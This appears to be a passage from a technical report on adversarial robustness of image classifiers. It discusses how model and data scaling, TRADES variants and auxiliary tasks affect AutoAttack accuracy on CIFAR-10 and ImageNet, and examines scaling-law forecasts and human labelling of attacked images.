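| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, with 100 million synthetic images | +7.6 points | RobustBench |
| ViT-B/2 to ViT-L/2 | +0.9 | Wu and colleagues |
| Three times as much training, ViT-B/2 | +1.2 | Wu and colleagues |
| ViT-L/2 and five times as much training | +3.7 | Wu and colleagues |
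| Weight averaging, on a modified WideResNet | +1.0 | RobustBench |
| Label smoothing, ViT-B/2 | +0.4 to +0.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| Best instead of worst TRADES weight between 2 and 6, ViT-B/2 | +0.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| A revised TRADES loss, WideResNet-28-10 | +0.4 | RobustBench |

These ablations do not show what TRADES itself adds, since none of them replaces it with plain PGD training.

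Model size also helps on ImageNet. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested many robust networks on the same 1,000 images. In one family of convolutional networks, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.1% with 29 million parameters to 60.5% with 198 million.

The last 3.7 points took about 16 times as much training time. Wu and colleagues trained both transformers on the same system of Google's TPU processors. Based on their reported speeds, and assuming an epoch is 50,000 images, training took about 2.6 hours for the basic ViT-B/2 and 43 hours for the best ViT-L/2.

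### Auxiliary tasks and equivariance among the leaders

No network in the CIFAR-10 top ten is known for using an auxiliary task or for having more built-in symmetry than ordinary convolutions provide. The ViT-L/2 has less built-in shift symmetry than the networks it beat.

The CIFAR-10 entries that use this report's methods rank much lower. Chen and colleagues' ensemble of three self-supervised networks has 51.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, LLR has 52.84% and CURE has 38.50%. A network trained with a Jacobian-based regulariser has 0.26%. The first two are close to the original TRADES network's 53.08%. All of these entries date from 2018 to 2020 and use no synthetic data, so their low ranks are mostly due to their age.

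One exception on ImageNet is MIMIR, which uses a self-supervised task to pre-train a network by having it fill in the missing parts of masked images. In tests by Reznik and colleagues, a Swin-L pre-trained with MIMIR had 79.0% clean and 61.4% robust accuracy, while a Swin-L adversarially trained without MIMIR had 79.7% and 62.3%. The robust scores differ by only nine images out of 1,000, so the self-supervised task gave no visible advantage, though the two training recipes may differ in other ways. A Swin-L from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, apparently trained with their gradient penalty, which needs less compute, reached 55.5% robust accuracy.

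The RobustBench leaderboard is an incomplete guide to what works. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench*. It also excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation at test time, such as the equivariance repair of Mao and colleagues. Auxiliary tasks may also be absent from the top because nobody has combined them with hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

### How far scaling can go

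Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robustness depends on scale by training WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They described the adversarial loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match the statistics of real ones.

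With good synthetic images, extra computation is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With a hundred times the computation, the network should be about nine times as large and the dataset about eleven times as large. With the worst images in the study, most of the extra computation should go into enlarging the network.

Following this advice improved results. The previous leading network had 267 million parameters, more than the formula recommends, and reached 70.69%. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same computation, reached 71.59%. This gain was twice that of the revised TRADES loss on a smaller network.

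Bartoldson and colleagues forecast that, with further scaling, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited, perfect synthetic data. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024. Training their best network took somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, or about a month on one such processor at full speed.

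The estimate extends the fitted curves by a factor of a billion, so a small error in an exponent could change it greatly. It also assumes WideResNets and one training method. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that other architectures may follow a better curve, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better algorithms and architectures rather than more computation alone.

### When the correct label is no longer clear

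The predicted limit of 90% may come partly from the test. At 8/255, an attack on a robust network sometimes changes what people see in a picture. To measure how often this happens, three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had defeated the team's best network.

They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning too few of the four people could recognise the original class with enough confidence. Of these, 39% clearly showed an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest were ambiguous. If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

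That agreement is suggestive, but the attack did not cause all of the human errors, because people also mislabelled some of the unmodified versions. Their accuracy was 25% higher on the unmodified versions. If that means percentage points, their error rate on those was about 11%, which would account for roughly 3 of the 9.5 missing points. The 90.46% figure also does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network and not the people.

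Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The network's score could only rise, because the study looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. The network remains far less accurate than people with or without these images.

Closing this gap would not make a network see images the way people do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Seventeen robust networks that were not used to create the images agreed with people only 67.3% of the time on average, and the more robust networks did not agree with people more often.

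### Why gains shrink

The scaling formula suggests one reason why an improvement to a small baseline can disappear. Suppose β is 0.5 and a regulariser halves B, so that the network learns as much from fewer images. Going from one million to 100 million training images then makes the whole data term ten times smaller, and the regulariser's benefit shrinks with it. Only a method that lowers E keeps its full benefit at every scale. The most direct test would be to fit such curves with and without an auxiliary task, but nobody appears to have done this.

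Adversarial weight perturbation adds less when extra data is available. On a WideResNet-34-10 without extra data, it raised robust accuracy from the 53.08% of TRADES to 56.17%. On a WideResNet-28-10 with extra real images, it improved on an earlier method by only half a point, from 59.53% to 60.04%. Its main benefit is reducing robust overfitting, and extra images already prevent much of that overfitting. Similarly, the adversarial contrastive pre-training of Jiang and colleagues produced a smaller gain on a wide network than on a ResNet-18.

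A weak baseline can also exaggerate a gain. Without extra data, the revised TRADES loss beats the original TRADES network by four points, but it beats weight perturbation on the same architecture by less than one point. With 20 million synthetic images, its advantage over the usual loss is 0.4 points. Recent papers still report their largest gains on small models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports a gain of 4.99 points from adding a component to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Results for MeanSparse, which also modifies activations, show why such a gain needs to be tested on a leading model with an attack adapted to the change.

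A fair comparison should also give each method the same amount of computation. Wu and colleagues gained 1.2 points by training the same transformer three times as long, so an auxiliary task that triples training time needs to gain more than that.

### Where auxiliary tasks may still matter

Auxiliary tasks help most when a dataset has many images but few labels. Jiang and colleagues' pre-training helped far more when 1% of CIFAR-10 was labelled than when 10% was. An organisation with a large archive of photographs may have labels for a similarly small share of them.

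When real images are scarce, a diffusion model has little to train on, and its output may be poor. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that low-quality synthetic data limits the benefits of scaling. CIFAR-100 is a mild example of scarcity, with 500 real training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) introduces a training method that reached 36.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.98% for an earlier method, when both used 50,000 synthetic images. That is a large gain from the training method alone, but the leading CIFAR-100 recipe on RobustBench uses a thousand times as many synthetic images.

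Medical imaging is the obvious application, but the evidence for auxiliary tasks there is weak because *GAT*'s large gain on chest X-rays was measured against a very poor baseline. A convincing test would start from a small set of medical images and compare training with an auxiliary task to training with synthetic images from a generator fitted to the same set, using the same total computation for each.
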